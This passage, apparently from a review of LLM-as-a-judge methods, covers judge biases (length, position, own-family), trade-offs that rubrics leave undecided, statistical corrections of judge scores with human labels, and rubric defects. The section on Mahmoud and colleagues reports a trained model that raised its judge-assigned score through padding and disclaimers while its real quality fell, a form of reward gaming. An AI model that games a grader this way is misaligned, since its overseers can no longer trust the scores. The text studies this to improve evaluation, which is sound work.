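Judges may share a bias toward longer responses. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. When all the summaries were forced to a set length, the figure fell to 57%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no link between length and verdict on MT-Bench in any of 21 judges, so the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task.

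### Position bias

In Anand's test, a response shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same response shown second, which is more than the median published improvement of 7.0 points. The advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so a researcher cannot remove it by subtracting a constant. Only 15.9% of the papers that Anand audited controlled the order of presentation.

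*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in four families of open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged every pairing of the four families' responses to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

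Uncertainty alone cannot explain a reversal rate above 50%. Suppose a judge picks a given response with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order. Its verdict reverses if it picks each response once, which has probability $2p(1-p)$ and peaks at 0.5 when the judge is guessing. If the judge instead ignores content and picks the first response with probability $q$, the probability of a reversal is $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which can be much higher. Gemma's rate corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.88.

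More recent judges show less position bias on average, but they differ widely. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Anand's measure, which subtracts one position's win rate from the other's, would give figures roughly twice as large. Qwen 3 8B was still among the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

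Average position bias can also be small even when many verdicts are unstable, because reversals that favor the first response cancel those that favor the second. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict in about 30% of cases when the order of the two responses was swapped, and GPT-5.4 did so in 21% to 28%.

Judges don't always favour the first response. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a study of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second. Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could reverse the bias.

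Zheng and colleagues' remedy, running each comparison in both orders, also lets a researcher measure the bias. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, separates the real difference from the order effect with simple arithmetic. Let $s(A,B)$ be the judge's preference for the first response when A comes first, and $s(B,A)$ the same when B comes first. Then

$$\text{real difference} = \frac{s(A,B)-s(B,A)}{2} \qquad \text{order effect} = \frac{s(A,B)+s(B,A)}{2}$$

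If the judge prefers A by 0.3 when A comes first, and B by 0.1 when B comes first, the real difference is 0.1 in favour of A and the order effect is 0.2.

Swapping the order of the responses doubles the number of calls and can discard information. If the judge returns only a winner, a pair whose winner changes with the order counts as a tie, even if the judge detected a small difference that the order effect outweighed. With Gemma as the judge, about four-fifths of the pairs would be ties.

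Order also affects pointwise scoring. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges tend to choose score options at particular positions in the rubric's list, and that shuffling the options reduces this bias.

### Judges that favour their own model family

Swapping doesn't correct for a judge that favours certain models. Awuni and colleagues measured this bias by comparing how often a model family's responses won under different judges. Counting ties as half a win, Qwen's responses won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average with the other three. Yi's responses won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others, so the difference was 7.6 points for both families.

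Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families gives an advantage of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, because Qwen's responses were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. With the better method, all four families had a positive advantage, averaging 6.7 points. The advantage persisted after controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs.

Judges may favor text from their own family partly because it is more familiar. Such text was easier for them to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though that doesn't establish a cause. In the notation above, the family advantage is a system-by-judge effect, so pairwise comparison doesn't eliminate such effects. In the running example, most of the advantage should cancel because the same model writes both sets of responses, but it wouldn't if the developer were comparing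 models from two companies.

### Trade-offs that the rubric never settled

A stable, unbiased verdict can still depend on a value judgement that nobody made openly. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions cost, while Response B briefly recommends one option.

| Item | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
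|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and under the second B wins by the same margin. If the rubric allows both weightings, it doesn't determine a winner, so a judge that picks one has applied a weighting of its own. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the judge doesn't state that weighting.

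They also give an exact test. Let $x_i$ be 1 if only A passes item $i$, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both pass or both fail. A's weighted lead is $\sum_i w_i x_i$. The rubric supports A only if this lead is positive under every weighting the rubric allows, and B only if it is always negative. In the travel example, the lead ranges from −0.40 to 0.40.

In the running example, a pairwise verdict could hide the trade between caution about diagnosis and missing warning signs that the item scores revealed.

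Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to find out how often judges do this. In the main test, the judge receives a list instead of the responses themselves. The list states, for each of five criteria, whether A or B is better or the two are equal. The judge may name a winner only if one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and must answer "underdetermined" if the criteria conflict. The instructions explicitly forbid weights and majority votes. Six open-weight judges, with reasoning switched off, correctly answered every case in which the criteria didn't conflict. But on the 1,345 conflicts, they picked an unsupported winner between 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the time.

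Some of these errors were position bias. GLM-4-9B picked the same position in both orders on 766 of the conflicts. Across the six judges, 577 verdicts favored the same response after the order was swapped. All of them favored the response that won more criteria, although the instructions forbade deciding by majority vote. A developer who checked only for order effects would have accepted these verdicts.

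Models that reason before answering do much better when they have a clear rule. Three reasoning judges broke it only twice in 9,720 judgments on conflicts, and GPT-6.1-sol, reading full responses, never broke it in 400. But when the prompt didn't say how to handle trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of those 400 judgments, and in 119 of them it gave no premise for doing so. So with current models, the instructions are more of a problem than the judge's ability to follow them.

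### Declared weights and undecided pairs

One reply is to state the weights. The ordinary rubric formula already does this, though equal weights are also a choice, and a doctor might reject them. Developers who can't agree on exact weights can state a range. Pan and colleagues tried this on human ratings of four qualities. When the winner had to be at least as good on all four and better on at least one, they could decide 78.0% of pairs. Limiting each weight to between 20% and 40% raised that only to 80.5%, and the extra decisions were less accurate. They contradicted the rater's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the decisions made without weights.

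Another reply is to let the judge answer "undecided", but this can backfire. Zarei and colleagues found that with a forced choice, swapping the order of the responses reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts. Adding an "equal" option to the plain question made the judges less consistent in six of eight set-ups, because they often called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. When judges rated separate qualities after writing an analysis of each, the option reduced inconsistency to between 11% and 36%, but only 9% to 29% of comparisons had a stable winner. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of the remaining pairs really were equal.

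Some ties are certainly wrong. For *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) wrote 100 pairs of answers that reached the same correct result, but one answer in each pair omitted or weakened a step in the reasoning. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Judges strictly instructed to ignore citations stopped rewarding them for their own sake, but also began to call some of these pairs ties. Removing the citations first and then comparing the answers recovered nearly all the lost distinctions.

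A win rate should come with the number of undecided pairs. If a new system prompt wins on 30 prompts, loses on 20 and leaves 50 undecided, its win rate is 60% of the decided pairs, or 55% if each undecided pair counts as half a win.

Comparison and rubrics can also work together. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark in which models propose hypotheses, uses head-to-head comparison to rank models and rubric scores to diagnose their weaknesses. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers by quality. But it cites a test on US law exams in which a pairwise judge given the rubric performed only as well as ordinary rubric scoring. Requiring the judge to give a reason for each criterion as it compares might combine the strengths of both methods, but according to the review, no one has tested this.

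## The case for correcting judge scores with human labels

Item-by-item scoring and direct comparison are both meant to improve the judge's verdicts. The statistical approach leaves the verdicts as they are and corrects their average, as epidemiologists do with screening tests. If they screen 10,000 people with an imperfect test, they know roughly how often it is wrong in each direction, so they adjust the share of positive results to estimate the share of people who are ill.

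In the first section, the judge passed 81 of 100 chatbot conversations, although only 72 of the 100 were accurate. If it passed 81% of a thousand similar conversations, 72% would be a better estimate of the accurate share than 81%. A researcher can make this correction by estimating how common the judge's mistakes are, without improving the judge or explaining why it makes them.

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

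Take a single condition and a single yes-or-no item. Let $\theta$ be the share of responses that truly meet the item and $p$ the share that the judge passes. The passes include correct ones, at a rate equal to sensitivity, and false ones, at a rate of 1 minus specificity:

$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity is 0.80, and 700 of 1,000 responses truly meet the item. The judge passes 630 of those 700 and wrongly passes 60 of the other 300. Its pass rate is 69%, close to the true 70%, because the 70 responses it wrongly fails nearly cancel the 60 it wrongly passes.

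Now suppose that only 300 of the 1,000 responses meet the item. The same judge passes 270 of them and 140 of the other 700, so its pass rate is 41% when the true rate is 30%. The judge is no worse than before, but there are now more bad responses for it to pass by mistake. The two kinds of error cancel exactly when

$$\theta = \frac{1-Sp}{(1-Se)+(1-Sp)}$$

which is two-thirds for this judge. It overstates any true rate below that and understates any above it. A researcher who checked its average on good responses could conclude that it was unbiased, and then get a badly inflated score for poor ones.

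Because this error is systematic, scoring more responses only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on 1,000 responses. The usual 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at the few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

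### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = \theta J + (1-Sp)$, where $J$ is Youden's J. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the observed 69%, the corrected rate is (0.69 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or 0.70. For the observed 41%, it is 0.21/0.70, or 0.30. Both are exactly right because the example assumes the judge's error rates are known.

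In practice a researcher has to estimate them from a calibration set, which adds uncertainty. With $n$ responses scored by the judge, and a separate calibration set in which humans passed $m_1$ responses and failed $m_0$, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

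The three terms come from the limited number of judged responses, the uncertainty in specificity, and the uncertainty in sensitivity. With 1,000 judged responses and 100 human labels of each type, the corrected 95% interval for a true pass rate of 30% runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. The interval around the raw pass rate is much narrower, from 0.38 to 0.44, but excludes the true rate. For a true pass rate of 70%, the corrected interval is ±0.08, and judging unlimited responses would reduce it only to ±0.07, because most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of human labels.

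Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each estimated rate, so that a judge with no mistakes in a small calibration set doesn't count as perfect. The figures above leave out this adjustment. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. In this test, $\theta$ is a model's win rate among human voters. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge and 10% of the pairs for calibration, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits for each of six models. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, so a win rate of 50% would have a margin of 9 to 13 points either way.

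### Which responses should humans label?

A researcher can narrow the interval by choosing how many calibration responses of each type to label. When few responses truly meet an item, false passes do most of the damage, so it pays to measure specificity more precisely. For a judge with low error rates, Lee and colleagues show that the best division is roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}$$

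They start with a pilot of about ten responses of each type, estimate the two error rates, and use this formula to split the remaining labels between the two types. In the example with a pass rate of 41%, the formula assigns 134 of the 200 labels to responses that fail the item and 66 to responses that meet it. This narrows the interval modestly, from ±0.093 to ±0.086, without extra labels. But nobody knows a response's type before a human has read it, so the method needs existing labels or responses of known quality.

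Human labels alone can give a more precise estimate than corrected judge scores. If humans labelled 200 randomly chosen responses and the researcher ignored the judge, the interval for the true rate of 70% would be ±0.06, narrower than the corrected ±0.08. Lee and colleagues derive a condition which implies that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 for this correction to be more precise than human labels alone. Even at 0.90, the correction is more precise only for true rates between about 17% and 83%.

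None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it. A judge's reputation is therefore not enough to show whether it meets the condition, since the same model can be accurate enough for one task and not for another.

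### Starting from the human average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It takes the human average as its starting point, and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of the draw in choosing which responses to label. Its refined version is PPI++, from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar h_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{cal}})$$

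Here $\bar h_{\text{cal}}$ is the human pass rate on the calibration set, and $p_{\text{cal}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the calibration set and on the unlabelled responses. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge's scores affect the estimate.

Suppose humans label 100 responses, drawn at random from 1,000, and pass 66. The judge also passes 66 of the 100, of which the humans passed 59 and failed 7. But it passes 69% of the other 900, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than the rest. With a $\lambda$ of 0.65, the estimated pass rate is 0.66 + 0.65 × (0.69 − 0.66), or about 0.68.

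The judge's bias drops out because it affects both of the judge's pass rates equally. If $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate is just the human average. If it is 1, the estimate follows the judge's shift in full, as the original PPI did. The value that minimises the variance is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, z)}{(1 + m/n)\,\text{Var}(z)}$$

where $h$ is the human label, $z$ is the judge's verdict, $m$ is the number of labelled responses and $n$ the number of unlabelled ones. The weight is large when the judge's verdicts track the human labels and small when they don't. In large samples, PPI++ with this weight is never less precise than human labels alone.

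*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction has the same form, since it equals the human average plus the judge's shift multiplied by $1/J$. Unlike PPI++, it scales the judge's shift up instead of down. In the example, $1/J$ is 1.45, so the corrected score is 0.66 + 1.45 × 0.03, or 0.70.

PPI++ gains precision by being more cautious. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

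$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of human labels, $N$ is the total number of responses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human labels. For a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 and a true rate of 70%, $\rho^2$ is about 0.48. If humans label 200 responses and the judge scores another 1,000, the estimate is about as precise as one from 330 human labels alone. Its 95% interval is ±0.05, which is narrower than the ±0.06 from the 200 human labels alone, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a wider interval of ±0.08.

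Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, provided the calibration set is a random sample. They also tested both corrections on Chatbot Arena votes, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Claude Opus 4 against three other models. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Those from Rogan-Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they covered most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

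That result is little evidence that the judges helped, though. Each comparison had about 41 to 49 human labels, and by the usual formula those alone would give an interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46. PPI++ kept their verdicts from harming the estimate, but the verdicts apparently carried too little information to make it more precise.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers testing a new flagship model often face this limit because no stronger judge exists.

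### When the judge is barely better than guessing

The Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unreliable as $J$ approaches 0. The judge's pass rate rises by only $J$ points for each point of real improvement, so the correction has to divide by $J$. This also multiplies the noise by $1/J$, so the variance grows as $1/J^2$. An error of 1 point in the pass rate becomes an error of 1.4 points in the estimate when $J$ is 0.70, and 10 points when $J$ is 0.10.

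At that point the correction can add more error than it removes. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55 and the true rate is 60%. The raw pass rate is 51%, 9 points too low. With 1,000 judged responses and 100 labels of each type, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 39 points, so it is likely to be much further from the truth than the raw score. Fiedler notes that epidemiologists have known of this danger since at least 2003.

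Fiedler also provides two real cases. Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged whether its reasoning led to the correct answer, which the judge couldn't see. The answer key supplied the truth. A third of the questions served for calibration, and both corrections used the same labels:

| | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.14 |
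| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.334 |
| Raw pass rate | 0.699 | 0.723 |
| Rogan-Gladen (95% interval) | 0.575 (0 to 1) | 0.019 (0 to 0.378) |
| PPI++ (95% interval) | 0.806 (0.755 to 0.855) | 0.370 (0.322 to 0.421) |

In biology, the raw pass rate was closer to the true accuracy than the Rogan-Gladen estimate, whose interval covered every possible value. In law, the judge passed 72% of the wrong answers, which made the raw pass rate more than twice the true accuracy, so it needed correcting. PPI++ came within 4 points of the true accuracy in both subjects. As J falls, the weight $\lambda$ that PPI++ gives the judge's scores falls towards 0, and its estimate approaches the average of the human labels.

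Even with a good judge, correcting scores with too few human labels can make a ranking worse. When Lee and colleagues ranked six Chatbot Arena models with GPT-4.1 as judge, the raw win rates gave the correct order in 86% of splits and the corrected ones in only 46%. With four times as many pairs for calibration, correction raised the share of splits with the correct order from 61% to 75%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) objects to estimating the judge's error rates first and applying them afterwards, and proposes constrained maximum likelihood instead. In basic maximum likelihood, a researcher fits the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together, choosing the values that make all the data most probable. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels, basic maximum likelihood is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

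### What the correction takes for granted

Every version of the correction treats the human label as the truth. If the labellers are too lenient, the corrected score will be too high by the same amount, and where they disagree with each other, it isn't clear what the corrected score is estimating.

The calibration responses must also resemble the ones being scored, in a way that depends on the method. Rogan-Gladen requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, though the share of good responses may differ. PPI++ requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of the whole. Suppose a researcher chooses 200 calibration responses so that half meet the item, then scores 1,000 responses of which 30% do. With the judge from the earlier example, Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.30 on average, but PPI++ gives about 0.42, no better than the raw 0.41. Dividing the labels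 between response types, as Lee and colleagues recommend, therefore suits their correction but would bias ordinary PPI++.

Rogan-Gladen's requirement is also easy to break. If the bad responses in the calibration set were so obvious that the judge caught 95% of them instead of 80%, the corrected estimate would also be 0.42. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, though this leaves fewer labels for each group. The risk of breaking the requirement is greater when two conditions share one calibration set.

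Arawjo gives practical rules for PPI++. Humans should label at least 30 randomly chosen responses per condition, and 15 is the absolute minimum. The judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is 0.4 or more, but if it is below 0.2, a researcher may as well analyse the human labels alone. Any adjustments to the judge's prompt must be made using responses outside the calibration set, because a prompt tuned on that set will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere.

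### From one item to a whole rubric

A rubric score combines many items, so to use Rogan-Gladen, the developer in the running example would need the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each of the ten items. A person can label all ten in one reading of a response, but some items may have too few failures for a good estimate of specificity. If 95% of responses meet an item, a random sample of 200 labeled responses includes only about ten that fail it.

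The correction also works for scales with more than two grades. Instead of sensitivity and specificity, it uses a table of how often the judge gives each grade to responses of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades when reviewing 1,000 papers on a six-point scale. The judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average when 250 deserved it, and the correction lowered the estimate to 265. But the table for a six-point scale has 36 entries, and rare grades leave some entries with hardly any data.

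PPI++ avoids most of this because it works on any numerical score. The developer can have humans apply the full rubric to a random sample of responses, and use the total scores in place of the pass rates. If the human scores average 0.70 on the sample, and the judge's scores average 0.78 on the sample and 0.80 on the other responses, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives a corrected score of 0.71. However, a corrected total doesn't show which rubric items the judge got wrong.

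## Faults in the rubric and faults in the judge

Correcting a judge's scores with human labels brings them closer to what careful people would decide under the same rubric, but it doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. If the developer in the running example had forgotten item 3, on warning signs, even a perfect judge would have missed the harm that the new system prompt did. So a researcher with a misleading score has to find out whether the fault is in the rubric, which would need rewriting, or in the judge, which could be replaced or have its scores corrected.

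### Telling the two apart

Some judge errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right score. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task in Django, a web framework, where the fix was to change one default setting. Four AI systems submitted patches that made the same effective change and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. The rubric was the same for all four, so the judge must have been wrong at least once.

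Reading the verdict next to the item reveals other errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of judges that overlooked a stated requirement or added one that wasn't in the item. In one case, a judge passed a response because it was in English, the language the user had written in, although the item required something else.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two faults on a larger scale. They looked for judge failure by changing the judge while keeping the responses and rubrics fixed, and for the limits of the rubric by keeping strong judges and removing the rubric. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with rubric scores as the reward. The judge during training was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the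 same responses.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share, by weight, of the items the training judge had just begun to pass were rejected by all three panel members. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel can also be wrong, but its members agreed fairly well with human experts on other responses, with a macro F1 of about 0.8.

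GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. In 36% of cases, the item contained several requirements and the judge passed a response that met only some. In the rest, the judge gave credit for something missing or only loosely related. The similar mix suggests that certain items are hard for any judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), 5 of 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of a judge's 85 errors. Rewriting those five might remove up to 29% of the errors without changing the judge, so a judge's error rate depends partly on the rubric.

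### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues' other comparison shows that a better judge cannot fix a fault in the rubric. They compared the responses of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those of the original model. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. Its responses were nearly three times as long.

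The likely explanation is the imbalance in Mahmoud and colleagues' 12,956 items, where presence items carry about ten times as much weight as absence items. More than half of the presence weight is on items that require one specific statement. It is easy to list the facts that a good answer contains, and much harder to list all the ways in which an answer can mislead or ramble. Training then moved the two groups in different directions:

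| Items | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presence items | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Safety disclaimers only | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All absence items | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Checks that claims are true | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The total score rose by 13.5 points. Disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, account for more than a fifth of that rise.

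An obvious remedy is to put more weight on absence items, but these figures suggest that it wouldn't be enough. With presence items up by 14.9 points and absence items down by 2.0, the total would still have risen unless absence items had more than 88% of the weight. The items that check for truth even improved slightly, while the panel without a rubric found the answers less accurate. The rubrics apparently needed different absence items, and not only heavier ones. (A model trained on other weights would also have learned other habits, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide.)

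There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the reversal. The judges without a rubric still had instructions to score conciseness and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, so a model that tripled the length of its answers was bound to score worse. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe the link between presence items and lower quality as a correlation, and they trained only one model per set-up. But a check on HealthBench, which gives more weight to absence items (22.5%), fits their explanation. The verdicts with and without the HealthBench rubric agreed on 58.5% of the pairs that had a clear winner, compared with 27.8% for the original rubrics.

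A rubric made mostly of presence items favours the condition with longer answers. In the running example, the new system prompt includes an instruction to keep answers short, so it could lose points even if the judge made no mistakes and readers preferred the shorter answers.

### A catalogue of rubric defects

To find out what else goes wrong, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, had three experts criticise 85 rubrics from five collections. The experts made 255 annotations and revised their list of defects until new rubrics stopped adding to it. The current version of the paper has nine:

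| Defect | Task | Faulty rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal or assumption | Write a haiku about winter | Points for five academic citations and a reference list |
| Missing requirement | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points only for tone, grammar and spelling |
| Easy to game | Give a recommendation | Points for at least ten pros and ten cons |
| Needlessly rigid | Write Python code to read a data file | Points only for using one particular library |
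| Several requirements in one | Summarise an article | One item for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Subjective wording | Summarise a study | "Clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| No means of checking | Add up 30 invoices | "Totals are correct", with no answer key |
| Same quality counted again | Write an essay | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and ease of understanding |
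| Weights out of proportion | Advise whether to freeze a project | 15 points for the filename, one figure and headings; 1 point for the advice |

These defects distort the difference in scores between conditions. If the rubric omits a requirement, as with the forgotten warning signs, the scores won't show any difference in how well the conditions meet it. Counting clarity three times triples its effect on the score. With the weights in the last row, a memo that gives no advice can score 15/16, or 0.94.

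A rubric's wrong assumptions are often hard to spot. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five language models audit 50 tasks from BIXBench, a benchmark for biological data analysis. The most common problems were incomplete instructions and rubrics that accepted only the method in one reference solution. In a comparison, such a rubric favours whichever condition happens to use that method.

Contradictions between items also matter, though the list of nine omits them. Suppose a developer adds an item that limits the response to 30 words and keeps the one that requires every warning sign. For some illnesses, no response can meet both, and the weights determine which failure lowers the score more. As Pan and colleagues point out, a judge can agree with a human about the winner even when the rubric doesn't determine one, so a high agreement rate won't reveal the problem. *PReMISE* (2026),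 which reviews methods of auditing rubrics, describes a more direct way to test a written specification, which is to give it to several models and look for where their behaviour diverges.

Automatic methods find only some rubric defects. An earlier version of *RIFT* reported an F1 of up to 0.86 for detecting subjective wording, but the same classifier scored 0 on rubrics that were easy to game. The current version omits this result. Qi and colleagues planted known defects in sound rubrics and had a language model, in the role of five different experts, rate how necessary each item was. This method identified 75.0% of 720 planted defects, compared with 56.7% when they asked a model directly. The ratings fell sharply for items that were easy to game, rigid or aimed at the wrong goal, but barely changed when an item was left without a way to check it. Merging two items into one raised the average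 relevance even though it made the rubric worse.

A bad rubric can also be worse than none. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite a test on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs, each with only one correct response. GPT-4o picked the correct response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics that a model had generated naively.

### Verdicts that follow the wording

A rubric's form can affect the verdict even when its content is sound. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text of a rubric item is enough to predict the verdict. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge four models' responses to HealthBench prompts, then trained a small classifier to predict the verdicts from the items alone, without the conversations or responses. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80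 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses. If 95% of responses meet one item and 5% meet another, a classifier given only the item will predict the verdict correctly 95% of the time, even when the judge is perfect. HealthBench also has many penalty items, which describe serious mistakes that most responses avoid. The classifier could learn from their wording that the usual verdict is "not met".

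Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. They used another small model, Mistral-7B, to write pairs of responses in which one met a given item and the other violated it. Across 493 pairs, the judge passed the good response and failed the bad one 37.7% of the time, and did the reverse 17.8% of the time. If all the pairs were sound, Youden's J is the difference between these two rates, or about 0.20. This is strong evidence that the judge applied the items poorly, although both models are small and several generations old.

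The other test kept the response and reversed the meaning of the rubric item. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's. This evidence is weaker because most of the unchanged verdicts were fails on both versions, and some of those fails may be correct. For example, a response that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics".

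Numbers on a scale affect verdicts too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbering of rubric scales, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, and left the descriptions unchanged. They then converted each reversed score $s$ back to $6-s$. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same result both ways. Because judges also disagree with themselves when nothing changes, Kim and colleagues subtracted the agreement under reversal from the agreement between two ordinary runs:

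$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time but matched it only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, so $\Delta$ was 0.169. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%, and $\Delta$ was 0.042. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, $\Delta$ was positive in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs and zero in the other. It was above 0.02 in 30 pairs, and in 25 of those the 95% interval excluded zero.

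The numbering of a rubric's scale can shift some conditions' scores more than others, which makes comparing them unsafe. On BiGGen-Bench, where each prompt has its own rubric, reversing the scale changed the top-ranked model for two of the seven judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rank correlation between the model rankings under the original and reversed scales was only 0.286.

Averaging an ordinary run with a reversed one usually improved agreement with human ratings over a single run. However, scoring twice also reduces noise, and the mixed average never clearly beat both the average of two ordinary runs and the average of two reversed runs in 20 direct tests. Reversal is therefore more useful for detecting the problem than for correcting it.

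### Rules for writing items

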